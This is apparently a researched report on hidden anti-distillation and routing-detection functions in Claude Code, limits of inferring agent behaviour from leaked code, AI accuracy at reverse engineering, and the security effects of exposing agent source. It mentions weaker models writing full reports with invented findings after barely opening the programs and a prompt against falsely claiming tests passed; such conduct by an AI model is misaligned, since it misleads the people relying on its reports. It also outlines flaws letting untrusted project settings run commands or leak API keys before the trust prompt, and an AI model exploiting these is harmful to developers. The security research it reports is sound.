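Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed on X on 30 June that the function existed. Shihipar called it "an experiment we launched in March", meant to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation, in which someone copies a model by training another on its outputs. Shihipar wrote that the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove this one for a while.

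Unauthorized resale and distillation were both real problems. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, and a large trade has grown up to get around the restriction. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes "transfer stations", services that buy access abroad and redistribute it to users in China. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that some sell it for as little as a tenth of the normal price. Resellers could also supply the outputs needed for distillation, which Anthropic had accused several Chinese companies of, most recently Alibaba in June. Belanger (2026) notes in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* that distillation isn't illegal, but copying Claude this way breaks Anthropic's terms.

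The trade also explains why Anthropic might have hidden the marker in the prompt. A request sent through a reseller comes to Anthropic from the reseller's account and computers. The customer's own settings would normally be lost, but text in the prompt can still reach Anthropic.

The function had been in the program since early April, so Anthropic can't have introduced it because of the US government's 12 June decision to suspend foreigners' access to the models. Malwarebytes suggests that decision as another possible trigger.

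The function's start date is uncertain. Shihipar gave March, but Schmalbach's comparison puts its first public release in version 2.1.91, which The Decoder dates to 2 April. Anthropic may have tested the function internally first, or Shihipar may have meant when work on it began. Either way, it reached users within days after version 2.1.88 leaked, so the people who found it in June had only minified code to work from.

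屠 (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别"中国AI"的隐藏代码*, expected the code to be removed in the 1 July release, while 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*, expected this in the 2 July release. Shihipar had promised the removal for "tomorrow's release", so the time difference between California and China may explain the one-day difference. Chinese authorities later listed versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 as affected, which fits a removal in the next release.

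Anthropic did not publish a full technical account. Penligent notes that the company hasn't confirmed the range of versions, explained how its servers processed the markers or said how long it kept the data. Shihipar didn't explain why users hadn't been told, and The Decoder found no mention of the function in the release notes for 2.1.91.

### Spyware, a backdoor or a poor choice

Thereallo concluded that the marker was "not a malicious feature" but "a weird choice for a developer tool that asks for trust". A coding agent can read files, run commands and send code to other computers. Users can't check everything it does, so they have to rely on the vendor to be open about it. Thereallo thought that hiding the signal made Anthropic's other privacy claims harder to believe.

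In the title of the Reddit post, as reproduced by KOCPC (2026), LegitMichel777 went further and accused Anthropic of embedding "spyware". LegitMichel777 also called the secrecy "a fundamental violation of user trust" and warned that a program with so much access to a computer could be used to control it remotely or steal data. That is true of any coding agent, but the function did neither. Schmalbach thought the post described the mechanism correctly but that "spyware" was too broad a label, and preferred "covert route fingerprinting".

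On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database, a platform linked to the industry ministry, called the function a "security backdoor". It warned that Claude Code could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). This goes beyond what the developers found. The marker contained no identifier, and its only location information was whether the time zone was one of two Chinese settings. The code that Thereallo printed does add the user's email address, when available, to the same part of the prompt, but in a plain sentence separate from the marker. The term "backdoor" also usually means a hidden way into a system, and nothing in the published function gave Anthropic or anyone else that kind of access.

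Anthropic responded that people in China weren't supposed to be using Claude Code, Chow (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*. This defends the restriction but not the secrecy, and it doesn't apply to authorised users elsewhere whose gateways happened to match.

Alibaba had already banned its staff from using Claude Code at work, effective 10 July. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) reports that an internal notice cited "back-door risks". Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article. The company had other possible motives for the ban. It told staff to use its own coding product, Qoder, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). Anthropic had also accused it of distillation weeks before. Belanger also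 cites an anonymous source who told Reuters that Alibaba faced legal risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms of use. The ban is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the function was.

Antiy, a Chinese security company, analysed the client's code and behaviour and compared them with Anthropic's user documentation. In its report, *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, Antiy argues that two of Anthropic's roles already conflict and that Anthropic can't succeed in a third, as a "gatekeeper" for AI security. The code for a date sentence can't show whether this criticism of Anthropic's position is right.

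### The case for keeping the measure secret

If a vendor describes its defences against abuse, the people it wants to catch can learn about them too. Resellers who knew that the date sentence carried a marker would have had reason to look for it. Even a simple measure can catch careless resellers while it stays secret. Schmalbach accepted that Anthropic could reasonably try to detect fraud, shared accounts and unauthorised access.

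Thereallo and Schmalbach both thought Anthropic could have been more open. Thereallo suggested a documented data field and an entry in the release notes, which would probably have removed most of the measure's value. Schmalbach suggested, among other things, the more limited step of telling users that prompts may include information about routing. Anthropic could have done this without publishing the domain list or the encoding, though even this notice would have prompted some resellers to inspect their requests.

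Anthropic was already open about part of this. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that a spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said the company uses a range of changing detection systems, including identity checks. Users could therefore expect Anthropic to look for unauthorised access, but they had much less reason to expect a program on their own computer to alter an ordinary sentence to report on their settings.

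The argument for secrecy is also weaker for a measure that does little. Thereallo argued that any serious adversary could defeat the marker, so it would mainly catch ordinary developers with unusual setups. *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic defended the function as a security necessity. But Shihipar had already said that stronger measures were in place and that the team had wanted to remove this one for some time. By that account, Claude Code kept marking requests after Anthropic no longer needed it to. It was reasonable for Anthropic to keep the domain list secret, but much harder to justify saying nothing about the practice for three months.

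### Decoy tool definitions

Developers who read the source code leaked in March 2026 had already reported another hidden measure against distillation. When a feature flag was on, Claude Code added a field to its requests to have Anthropic's server insert fake tool definitions into the model's prompt. If a rival trained a model on copied Claude Code sessions, that model might learn to call tools that don't exist.

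The client contained a request for the server to supply decoys, so its code can't show what they looked like or whether the server ever inserted any. The code also doesn't fully explain how the decoys would work. Captured traffic doesn't include text that the server adds, so decoys could have entered a recording only through the model's output, for instance if the model tried to use a fake tool or listed it when asked what tools it had.

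The decoys count as an undisclosed function only if the flag was on for some customers; otherwise they were an unreleased feature. Any customers who had it on were affected, because fake definitions take up space in the context and the model might waste a step requesting one. The evidence for the date marker is stronger, because outsiders could reproduce its effect and an Anthropic engineer confirmed its purpose.

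The decoys raise less of a privacy concern than the marker because they reveal nothing about the user to Anthropic. But they could mislead researchers who ask Claude Code's model to list its tools. The model might list the same fake tool each time, and the researchers might take that consistency as a sign that the tool is real. Comparing the list with the tool definitions in the client would help to expose the fake.

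## When code supports a claim about behaviour

Few findings about an agent's client are as well supported as the marked date line in Claude Code. More often, someone finds a passage in the code and reports that the product behaves as the passage suggests, which may be true but doesn't follow from the code alone.

### Six premises

To get from "this text is in the package" to "the agent does this for its users", six things have to be true:

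1. The file is authentic: it came from the vendor, and nobody has altered it.
2. The copies that users install contain the code.
3. The code can run, and any flag that controls it is on.
4. No server replaces or overrides it.
5. It is still in the current version.
6. If the claim is about the model's conduct, the model follows the instruction.

Small doubts about each premise add up. If each of the six premises were 90% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53%. Narrower claims need fewer premises. For example, the claim that someone at Anthropic wrote a given instruction requires only that the file is authentic.

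### What the source shows about Kairos

Kairos, the always-on agent in the Claude Code source that leaked in March 2026, is a good test because its code is detailed but its status is unclear. Liu and colleagues describe a program that sends the model a "tick" at intervals when no user message is waiting, and the model decides whether to act or sleep. The program also tracks whether the user has the terminal in view, so that the agent can act more freely when the user is away. Each waking requires a call to the model, and Anthropic's servers discard their stored processing of the prompt after five minutes without activity, so the timing of the agent's sleep affects the cost of running it.

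Earlier research found that assistants that act unprompted help people complete more tasks, but that people like them less when they interrupt often. Liu and colleagues write that the design of Kairos resolves this tension. The source code can show that Kairos was designed to address the problem, but not that it succeeds, because that depends on how people respond to the running agent. Liu and colleagues also say they could not confirm that Kairos was active in production builds.

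### Authentic files and users' copies

The Kairos code is almost certainly authentic. Anthropic confirmed the leak, and the copy Liu and colleagues studied has about 1,884 files and 512,000 lines, which matches the totals Trend Micro reported.

Other material that circulated after the leak was less reliable as evidence. Barbaste and colleagues describe Claw Code, a community project that reimplemented Claude Code's architecture in Python and Rust and gained about 100,000 GitHub stars within days. Claw Code's source shows how the reimplementation works, which may differ from the original in any detail.

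Recorded traffic can be misleading too. When the open-source agent Pi runs on a customer's Claude subscription, it opens its system prompt with "You are Claude Code" and copies Claude Code's request headers and the capitalisation of its tool names. A recorded system prompt that begins with those words therefore doesn't prove that Claude Code sent the request.

The claim that customers had Kairos is false, because the build tool left the switched-off Kairos code out of the public program. A reader could check this by searching the minified program from the same release for the text that Kairos sends to the model. Not finding it would be good evidence that the code was left out, but not proof, because Claude Code stores some words in an encoded form that the search would miss.

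Differences between builds also affect simpler claims, such as how many tools an agent has. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Code may give its model as few as three tools in a simple mode and more than 40 in a full build for Anthropic's staff. A list of every tool in the source therefore doesn't describe any particular customer's agent. Barbaste and colleagues did not discover that Claude Code's numerical word limits applied only to staff builds until they rechecked the code for their July edition.

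### Code that never runs

Code that reaches users may still never run, because developers often leave old code in place after they stop using it. Aider's source, for example, contains three unused edit formats, which are ways for a model to express a change to a file. In April, Barbaste and colleagues sometimes gave Aider's total as 14 formats. In July they corrected it to 13, the number the program can select. Codex's repository still contains its early system prompt files, though no code refers to them any more. Someone who found one of these files could quote it accurately and still be wrong about the prompt Codex sends to its model.

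Other code runs only if the user changes a setting. Hermes can halt an agent that has made the same failing tool call eight times, but this feature is off by default, so Hermes only warns the model. OpenHands can run several tools at once, but its default limit is one.

Even careful researchers can overlook such conditions. Liu and colleagues state that all five methods for shortening the conversation run before every call to the model, although they note in their limitations section that the flag for context collapse varies between builds. Their evidence grading doesn't prevent this problem, because a claim gets the top grade if it cites a named file and function, whether or not that function runs for customers.

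A reader can look up a flag's value in the public program if the build fixes it. If a server sets the value instead, the vendor may have switched the feature on for only some accounts, so one user's result is weak evidence about other users.

### Text that a server can replace

An authentic, working file may still not contain the text a model receives. By July 2026, the Codex client was fetching each model's main instructions from a catalogue on OpenAI's servers, so the abandoned prompt files and the bundled copy of the catalogue could both differ from what the model received on a given day. A reader would have had to observe a running client to get that text.

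Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI's catalogue controls the levels of reasoning effort and the kinds of tools that Codex offers with each model, as well as the wording of its instructions. Two people with the same version of Codex could get agents that behave differently if OpenAI updated the catalogue between their sessions. A finding about Codex's instructions needs to include the date and the recorded text of the instructions, because the client's version number no longer identifies them.

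Mistral's agent, Vibe, uses GrowthBook, a service for running experiments on users, to choose between variants of the system prompt. Two users running the same version on the same day could therefore receive different prompts, and a reader who found both variants in the files wouldn't know which one a given user had.

A server couldn't have switched on Kairos in a program that didn't contain the code. Anthropic would have had to release another build, so the March source can't show whether later customers had the feature.

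### How quickly findings go out of date

New versions of agents come out frequently. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex, Qwen Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and OpenHands averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for the code editor VS Code and GitHub's command-line program over the same period. Some agents also update themselves without prompting the user, so users may not notice that they have a new version.

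For their comparison of eleven agents, Barbaste and colleagues had only the March source for Claude Code, which was more than a hundred version numbers behind the July release. They read July releases of nearly all the other agents, so their tables compare the March version of Claude Code with competitors that had had three more months of development. The researchers warn readers about this, but people who repeat a single number from the tables can easily leave out the warning. Some entries could have been updated, for instance by searching the July binary for tool names.

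A description of an agent's code can go out of date within three months. Between April and July, Codex grew from 621,000 lines of code to about 1.12 million, and Mistral Vibe grew by 77%. The number of agents that loaded some tool definitions only when the model needed them rose from one to three. Planning modes that let the model read but not edit spread from two of the four vendors' agents to all four. But Aider received only 18 commits in that period, so an April description of it was probably still accurate in July.

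From this experience, Barbaste and colleagues conclude that inventory claims, such as tool counts and feature lists, go out of date within weeks. Structural claims, such as those about the seven subsystems, the basic types of loop and the absence of general agent frameworks, have lasted longer.

The researchers also had to revise three of their April observations:

- **Features tied to one provider.** In April they thought that agents supporting many companies' models had to do without optimisations specific to one company. In July they found that Hermes, Pi and OpenCode had many of these optimisations, because their developers had written separate code for each provider.
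- **Size and sandboxing.** The link they had suspected between a large codebase and a built-in sandbox disappeared when they added two large agents without one.
- **Protocols between agents.** In April, agents used standard protocols to connect to editors and to outside agents. By July, OpenHands could also use one of these protocols to run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI inside itself, as interchangeable parts.

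Of the three observations, only the one about protocols clearly failed because the products had changed. The other two failed largely because the researchers had added agents that didn't fit the pattern. A larger sample might have prevented those two errors, but dating the observations better would not have.

These revisions also weaken the rule that structural claims last. In April the researchers regarded the link between size and sandboxing as structural, but it was gone by July. It is easier to identify structural claims afterwards than to predict which claims will last. Some claims also last because they are very general. Nearly any future coding agent will have a loop and some tools, so that claim is safe but gives little information about a particular product.

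### Requests and enforcement

Prompt text supports a claim about the model's conduct only if the model does what the text asks. Barbaste and colleagues called such text "a behavioral wish, not a mechanism" after finding that OpenCode describes its editing tool as making a check that the code doesn't make.

Claude Code and Hermes show the difference between instructing a model to do something and enforcing it in code. In staff builds, Claude Code's prompt told the model never to claim that all tests had passed when the output showed failures. To learn whether this worked, someone would have to watch the model in many sessions. Hermes handles a similar problem in code. If the model has edited program files and tries to finish without new evidence that the edits work, the program rejects the final answer and makes the model continue. The code supports a claim that the program will do this, but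 not that the model will then check its work well.

Kairos falls between the two, because code would send the ticks but the model would decide what to do about each one. Even if the feature were running, a reader couldn't tell from the source how often the agent would act without being asked.

### Harness changes with the model held fixed

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested whether changes to the harness could make an agent worse after an update, a decline users usually blame on the model. They kept the model the same and ran 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, which began as a copy of Gemini CLI adapted for the Qwen models, on the same 50 real software faults from SWE-bench Verified.

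Months of added features did not significantly improve the share of faults the agent repaired across the 35 releases, and some early releases did better than later ones. The later releases also used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls.

Releases with many new features tended to repair more faults and to cost more, while releases made up largely of bug fixes tended to cost more without repairing more. Drops in quality most often followed changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context. Changes to extensions and security were usually harmless. The project's automatic tests, which check whether the code works but not how well the agent performs, missed every specific drop that the researchers documented.

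These patterns are correlations across 35 releases, so they suggest where to look for a cause but don't establish one. The experiment behind the main result could have missed a modest improvement, because it used 50 tasks and each one counts for two percentage points. Its benchmark also doesn't measure better permission checks or a clearer display. The developers may have tuned later releases for newer models than the one in the experiment.

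OpenAI's reported gains on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a harness change can also have a large effect. The two results are compatible, because a few well-chosen changes can help a great deal even if a long series of ordinary releases does not. But a reader can't tell from the code which changes help. A new method of managing context can look like an improvement whether it raises the agent's success rate, lowers it or only makes each task more expensive.

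### Evidence for common claims

The table grades common claims by how much the vendor's files can establish without any test or outside information.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Strength of the files alone |
|---|---|---|
| "This version contains this text" | An authentic copy of that version | Sufficient |
| "Customers have this code" | The public build, not just the original source | Sufficient with the public build |
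| "The program does this under these settings" | A correct reading of the code, and preferably a test that reproduces the effect | Strong |
| "This feature is on for customers" | The flag's value in the public build or, if a server sets it, observations from many accounts | Strong for flags fixed in the build, weak for the rest |
| "The model receives this instruction" | A dated recording of the request, plus some evidence about text the server adds | Partial |
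| "The product still does this" | The same check on the current version | Weak if the files are old |
| "The model follows this instruction" | Repeated runs with and without it, on one model and one version | None |
| "This change made the agent better" | Repeated runs of both versions with the same model | None |
| "The vendor did this for that reason" | An explanation from the vendor and other facts that fit it | Weak, unless a comment gives the reason |

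### AI models as readers of compiled code

All of these grades assume someone has read the files correctly. AI models now do part of that reading, such as suggesting names for functions in a minified bundle. In *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple*, Leith (2026) measured how often two AI models made mistakes on a related task.

An iPhone sends location data to Apple in a format called protobuf, which labels each field with a number instead of a name. To make sense of a message, a reader needs its schema, which lists each field's name and type. Apple doesn't publish these schemas, so outsiders have to work them out from the compiled software that writes the messages.

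Leith chose 17 kinds of message and asked Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to reconstruct their schemas. Each message type within a schema went to a fresh subagent, so that no single agent had to keep track of everything. The models were instructed to mark a field as unresolved if the code didn't reveal its type, and a sandbox prevented them from looking up the answers. Leith then compared the models' schemas with those from Extractor, a program written for the purpose.

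| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Fields in the 17 schemas | 7,788 | 7,788 |
| Wrong or missing | 1,069 (13.7%) | 1,980 (25.4%) |
| of which the model got the field itself wrong | 339 | 255 |
| of which an earlier error spoiled the field | 730 | 1,725 |

Codex made fewer mistakes on individual fields than Claude but ended up with nearly twice as many fields wrong, because one mistake can affect many fields. A field can contain another message with its own numbered fields, and that message can contain others. Suppose field 3 of a request holds a place, and field 1 of the place holds its latitude. If a schema puts the place in field 4, software that relies on the schema won't find the latitude, even if the schema describes the place correctly.

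Codex made this kind of mistake near the top of a very large message, where it mixed up the numbers of three fields. The mistake spoiled 1,725 fields below them, 1,680 of which Codex had reconstructed correctly but attached in the wrong place. Claude's most damaging error was to put a placeholder in place of one message type, which cut off 697 fields.

The errors were hard to notice because nearly all of the faulty schemas still decoded messages without failing. In one field, Claude chose the wrong integer type, so a value of −5 would have appeared as 9. In another, it described a list of text as a list of numbers, so the text "0" became 48. Codex turned a count of photos into a yes-or-no value. When Leith used the models' schemas on real messages, only Codex's mixed-up field numbers made the software fail. With one of Claude's schemas, the software silently lost 70% of the values in the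 messages it decoded.

### Why real traffic missed most of the errors

Testing the schemas against real messages checks only the fields that appear in those messages. Leith had 1,057 messages from an iPhone 8, covering 15 of the 17 kinds. These 15 kinds have 7,407 possible fields, but only 806, or 10.9%, appeared in the recordings. A message normally includes only the fields it needs, and many of the fields belong to functions that the phone didn't use during the experiment.

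The models did much better on the fields that appeared in real traffic. Claude got 94.2% of these right, compared with 85.8% of all the fields in the same messages, and Codex got 95.9% right, compared with 73.7%. Someone who tested only with real traffic would therefore have greatly overestimated both models' accuracy. Leith estimates that such a test would miss almost 90% of the wrong fields, but going by these percentages, it would miss more than 95%.

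### Why a tested tool did better

Extractor recovers the same schemas with fixed rules. In Apple's code, each type of message has a routine that writes its fields one by one, and the instructions just before each write contain the field's number. Extractor follows every path through the routine from its starting point, so it skips code that can never run. It works out each field's name and type from the data the routine loads and the function the routine calls.

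The advantage came from testing, not from keeping AI out of the work, since Claude wrote all 21,000 lines of Extractor. Leith worked out the pattern that Apple's message code follows, used it to create messages with known schemas, and compiled them with a compiler from the same period as Apple's software. Extractor had to recover these schemas exactly. Leith also compared Extractor's results with schemas that other researchers had worked out by hand, and used Extractor to decode the recorded traffic.

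A test on known examples can expose a faulty rule, and correcting that rule fixes every field it affects. Testing a model the same way gives an error rate but doesn't show which of its later answers are wrong. Extractor was also faster, processing all of the relevant Apple code in about two minutes, while the models took roughly five days over the 17 schemas.

Leith used Extractor's output as the answer key, which would be circular without other checks. In 413 cases where a model gave a different type from Extractor, Leith checked Apple's code and found Extractor right every time. In 50 randomly chosen cases where Extractor and both models agreed, a manual check found no errors. A sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of a few per cent, but the models' error rates were far higher.

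The tests were necessary because the model that wrote Extractor made mistakes too. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) went through the transcripts of the tool's development and found that 15 of 105 rounds of coding had introduced an error that a later test run caught. Eight of the 15 errors were in the tests.

Leith also checked what Claude had told its user about the code. Its simple factual statements were right 94.3% of the time, its explanations of how existing code worked 91.1%, and its diagnoses of faults 89.3%. Between a fifth and a quarter of its replies contained at least one error. In one, Claude wrote that four functions had run "millions of times", though 33 seconds earlier it had counted fewer than 300,000 calls to each. These figures come from a single project, and AI models did the scoring, but a person checked 400 of their verdicts and agreed with nearly all.

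### Evidence in the models' favour

*Humans vs. Machines* reports better results for AI readers. The tasks were two small programs, each with seven things to understand. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 points on one and 6.0 on the other, compared with 6.7 and 5.5 for the ten best human analysts. The three strongest models took about 11 minutes per program, while the best humans took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

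This is consistent with Leith's results because the two studies measured different things. A model could earn all seven points by explaining the main workings of a small program, and the score didn't count false statements elsewhere in its report. Leith counted each of thousands of details. A model may therefore explain a program's purpose well but still be unreliable as the source of a complete list.

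In 12 of the 17 attempts that scored zero, the model made at most two useful requests to look at the program but still wrote a full report with invented findings. All of these attempts came from weaker models with downloadable weights. Such a failure would be dangerous for anyone who reads only the final report, but a reader could catch it by checking which parts of the program the model had opened.

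### How far this applies to agent code

Leith's error rates don't carry over directly to a product such as Claude Code. Apple's code was in processor instructions without readable field numbers, while a JavaScript bundle keeps its prompts and error messages as plain text. *Humans vs. Machines* found that models scored higher on average when they received the original source instead of a decompiler's version, by 0.8 points on one program and 0.6 on the other. The leading commercial models did not gain significantly as a group, but the best of them were already close to full marks.

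A single misreading of the code can lead to many wrong conclusions. Suppose an agent's minified code has a short function that returns true for the vendor's staff, and a model analysing the code misreads it as returning true for anyone who has logged in. The model's report would then list every staff-only feature that depends on the function as available to customers. Because the report would be consistent, checking one feature against another would not reveal the error.

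Recorded traffic is probably also an incomplete check for agents, as it was for the date marker, which appeared only under certain settings. The 10.9% figure, however, applies only to one phone and its messages.

Large programs are also hard for a single model to cover in full. When Leith gave each whole task to one agent instead of many, the agent got only 8.9% of the fields right, mostly because it stopped before reaching the rest. The leaked Claude Code source has about 512,000 lines, probably several million tokens, which is more than a model with a one-million-token context window can hold at once. A single model's summary of the whole program may therefore omit large parts without any sign of it.

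For questions with definite answers, researchers can follow Leith's example and have a model write a tool instead of a report. A script can list an agent's tool definitions, its imported libraries or the flags fixed in the public build. Researchers can test the script on an agent whose source is public. For example, OpenAI publishes both the source of Codex and the compiled program, so researchers could run the script on the compiled program and check the results against the source. They couldn't check claims about a developer's reasons this way, because those reasons may not be recorded in any file.

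A single important claim needs a simpler process. A person who uses a model to find a function can publish the code and the file's hash, as Thereallo did for the date marker, as long as someone reads that code first.

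## Whether exposure makes agents safer or less safe

The AI models that help researchers read an agent's code can also help criminals search it for security flaws. Cal.com, a company that makes scheduling software, closed its source code in 2026 for this reason, after five years of publishing it. Pumfleet, in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, compares open code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". Cal.com's product isn't an AI agent, but vendors of agents can make the same argument. It has three premises:

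1. Source code helps attackers find flaws.
2. Attackers couldn't find those flaws as easily without it.
3. Defenders gain less from published code than attackers do.

If all three are true, a vendor that publishes its agent's code makes its users less safe. Claude Code is a useful test case because security researchers found flaws in it both before and after its readable source leaked in March 2026.

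### Flaws found in the leaked source

At least two security companies found flaws because of the leak. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* reports that Claude Code sometimes asked the user about a command instead of blocking it, as the user's own rules required. A comment in the leaked source gave the programmers' reason for the shortcut that caused this, which readers of the minified program would have had to work out for themselves. The source also contained a newer version of the rule check that didn't have the flaw, but Anthropic hadn't switched it on in public builds.

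Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* describes three more flaws, in how the program passed certain settings and file names to the operating system. The company started its analysis on the evening of the leak and reported the flaws to Anthropic within hours.

Anthropic and Phoenix Security disagree about how serious these are. Anthropic closed two of the three reports as "Informative". It argued that an attacker would already need to be able to run code on the computer to exploit one of the flaws, and that the other behaviour was working as designed. Phoenix Security replied with eight situations in which an outsider might control the relevant setting without first running code. OSV's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026), a public record of one of the flaws, gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but that score assumes an attack from outside with no existing access, which is close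 to the point in dispute.

An attacker who has the source code is still a long way from a working attack. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* quotes Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium, who said the leak was not "a foolproof roadmap to exploitation". Phoenix Security's automated analysis found more than 100 possible problems, of which the company kept only eight for testing. However, AI models did much of the sorting, and the process took only hours. Bischoping also thought the source gave meaningful insight into how Claude Code enforces permissions. The first premise is therefore well supported.

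### The two settings-file flaws

It is harder to show that attackers need the source. Researchers at the security company Check Point found several serious flaws in Claude Code in 2025 by reading its documentation, experimenting with its settings and capturing its traffic. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three of them, two of which have numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

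Claude Code can read settings from a file stored with a project, so that a team can share them. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, the program asks whether to trust it. In both numbered flaws, some of the project's settings took effect before the developer answered. A stranger's project could therefore run commands on the developer's computer or obtain the developer's API key, which lets software use their Anthropic account.

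| | CVE-2025-59536 | CVE-2026-21852 |
|---|---|---|
| What took effect too early | Commands that start external tools | The address to which Claude Code sends requests |
| Possible harm | A stranger's code runs on the computer | A stranger obtains the API key |
| Reported to Anthropic | 3 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Fixed | 22 September 2025 | 28 December 2025 |
| Severity under CVSS 4.0 | 8.7 (high) | 5.3 (medium) |
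| Severity under CVSS 3.x | 8.8 (high) | 7.5 (high) |

In the third flaw, which Anthropic fixed in August 2025, the developer did get to answer the trust question, but the program then ran the project's hooks without asking again. The question hadn't made clear that it would.

Sources give different severity scores because they use different versions of CVSS, a standard method for rating flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database lists GitHub's CVSS 4.0 scores in *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) and *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) and Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) list scores from an older version.

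The assessors also made different assumptions about the API key flaw. The 7.5 score is based on a severe loss of confidential data with no action by the user, while the 5.3 score is based on a limited loss and some involvement by the user. Donenfeld and Vanunu's tests support the more severe estimate of data loss, because they could use a key for a shared workspace to obtain files that other team members had uploaded.

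Anthropic had fixed all three flaws and Check Point had published its findings before the leak, so the flaws did not result from the leak. The same researchers might have found them faster with the source code, however.

### Reading the minified program

Other researchers found flaws in the minified code. In 2025, Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate found two by reverse-engineering Claude Code with the help of language models. *An Evening with Claude (Code)* (Chester, 2025) recounts how a security engineer found another later that year, in a single evening. The flaw was in the rules Claude Code uses to decide whether a command is safe to run without asking the user.

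Chester began with Beber's published account of one flaw and another developer's post about a source map from an early release. Both helped, but the program had changed a lot since then. Chester soon got past Claude Code's check for debuggers and took it as a sign that the code contained something worth protecting.

The minified code did slow the work down. Chester couldn't read it methodically, so the search relied on spotting promising patterns and hours of trial and error. The security company Elastic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on programs scrambled with Tigress, an academic tool for making code hard to understand. Heavy scrambling greatly increased the time and computing cost of the analysis, though Elastic also found that language models can defeat various levels of scrambling. A vendor that scrambled its agent this heavily would slow attackers down, but it would also make functions like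 the marked date line harder for users to discover.

The leak therefore saved attackers time, but the code was already available to them. The second premise fits Cal.com better than Claude Code. Cal.com runs its service on its own servers, so closing the source can keep new code away from attackers altogether. Anthropic has to send the Claude Code client to every user, including any attackers.

### Do defenders gain less?

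People who report flaws also benefit from readable code. *Claude Code leak* (Herter, 2026) reports that Anthropic's changelog for version 2.1.90 includes a fix that appears to match Adversa AI's finding. The Decoder dates the next version to 2 April, so the fix reached users within about two days of the leak. Anthropic may not have needed Adversa AI's report to make the fix, because the newer version of the check already existed.

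Attackers can use a flaw while defenders are still getting it fixed, though. Anthropic fixed Chester's flaw within a week, but took 19 days to fix one of the settings-file flaws and 61 days to fix the other. An attacker who had found the API key flaw on the day Check Point reported it would have had two months to exploit it. Claude Code's automatic updates get a fix to users sooner once it is released, but they don't shorten the wait for its release.

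The public record is also biased, because security companies publish their findings to attract customers while criminals keep theirs secret. Adversa AI and Phoenix Security describe their own tests, not attacks on users, but someone may still have used the leaked source in an attack.

A vendor could run AI scanners on its own private code to try to get the benefit of inspection without the risk, but it would miss some flaws if, as Pumfleet complains, each scanning product finds different ones. Outside researchers with different tools would then be valuable because they could find what the vendor missed, though an attacker with a different tool might find it too.

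The British government faced the same question in 2026, when NHS England, which runs the health service in England, ordered its code repositories to be private by default from 11 May, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). The charity Patient Safety Learning reports that researchers had told NHS England that Mythos, an Anthropic model, could find severe flaws in open-source software used across the health service. One of those researchers, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, said that restricting access "will not improve security". Terence Eden argued on the blog shkspr.mobi that others had already copied the code and that AI tools could analyse closed programs as well as open ones.

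Three days after the deadline, the government issued its own guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. Its main recommendation was to "Keep open by default", because closing code can reduce scrutiny and reuse (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*). Under the guidance, a public body that wants to close some code should state who the attacker is, what publication adds and how the harm could realistically happen. Organisations should also prepare to fix flaws faster, whether their code is open or closed.

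In *Open by Default After AI*, written for the Open Source Security Foundation, Kimmich and John (2026) found no evidence that NHS England's closures had taken any meaningful advantage away from attackers. The foundation exists to support open source, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that the closures had no effect. But it is useful to ask what publication adds for agents too. If attackers already have the minified client, publishing the source adds names, comments and unreleased code. These make flaws easier for everyone to find, and whether users end up safer depends largely on who finds a flaw first and how quickly the vendor fixes it.

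A planned release is better for users than an accidental leak in one respect, because the vendor can first have the code reviewed and fix what the reviewers find. Anthropic had no such opportunity before its March leak, and attackers got the source on the same day as everyone else.

### Fake copies as bait

Trend Micro found that criminals exploited the publicity within 24 hours by offering fake copies of the leaked source on GitHub. The downloads installed Vidar, which steals information such as passwords, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their traffic through the victim's computer. One fake repository appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code" before it was removed, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026).

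The bait worked because people wanted a file that had no official download page, and the harm didn't depend on anything in Claude Code's source. Developers can read Codex CLI's code in OpenAI's own repository, so a fake copy has less appeal, though criminals can still imitate an open product.

It is also unclear how much extra harm the leak caused. Trend Micro traced the fake copies to a campaign that had been running since February 2026 and had imitated more than 25 software brands. Without the leak, the same criminals would probably have imitated another brand, but some people who went looking for the Claude Code source might never have come across the other fakes.

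### Codex CLI and the Pwn2Own contest

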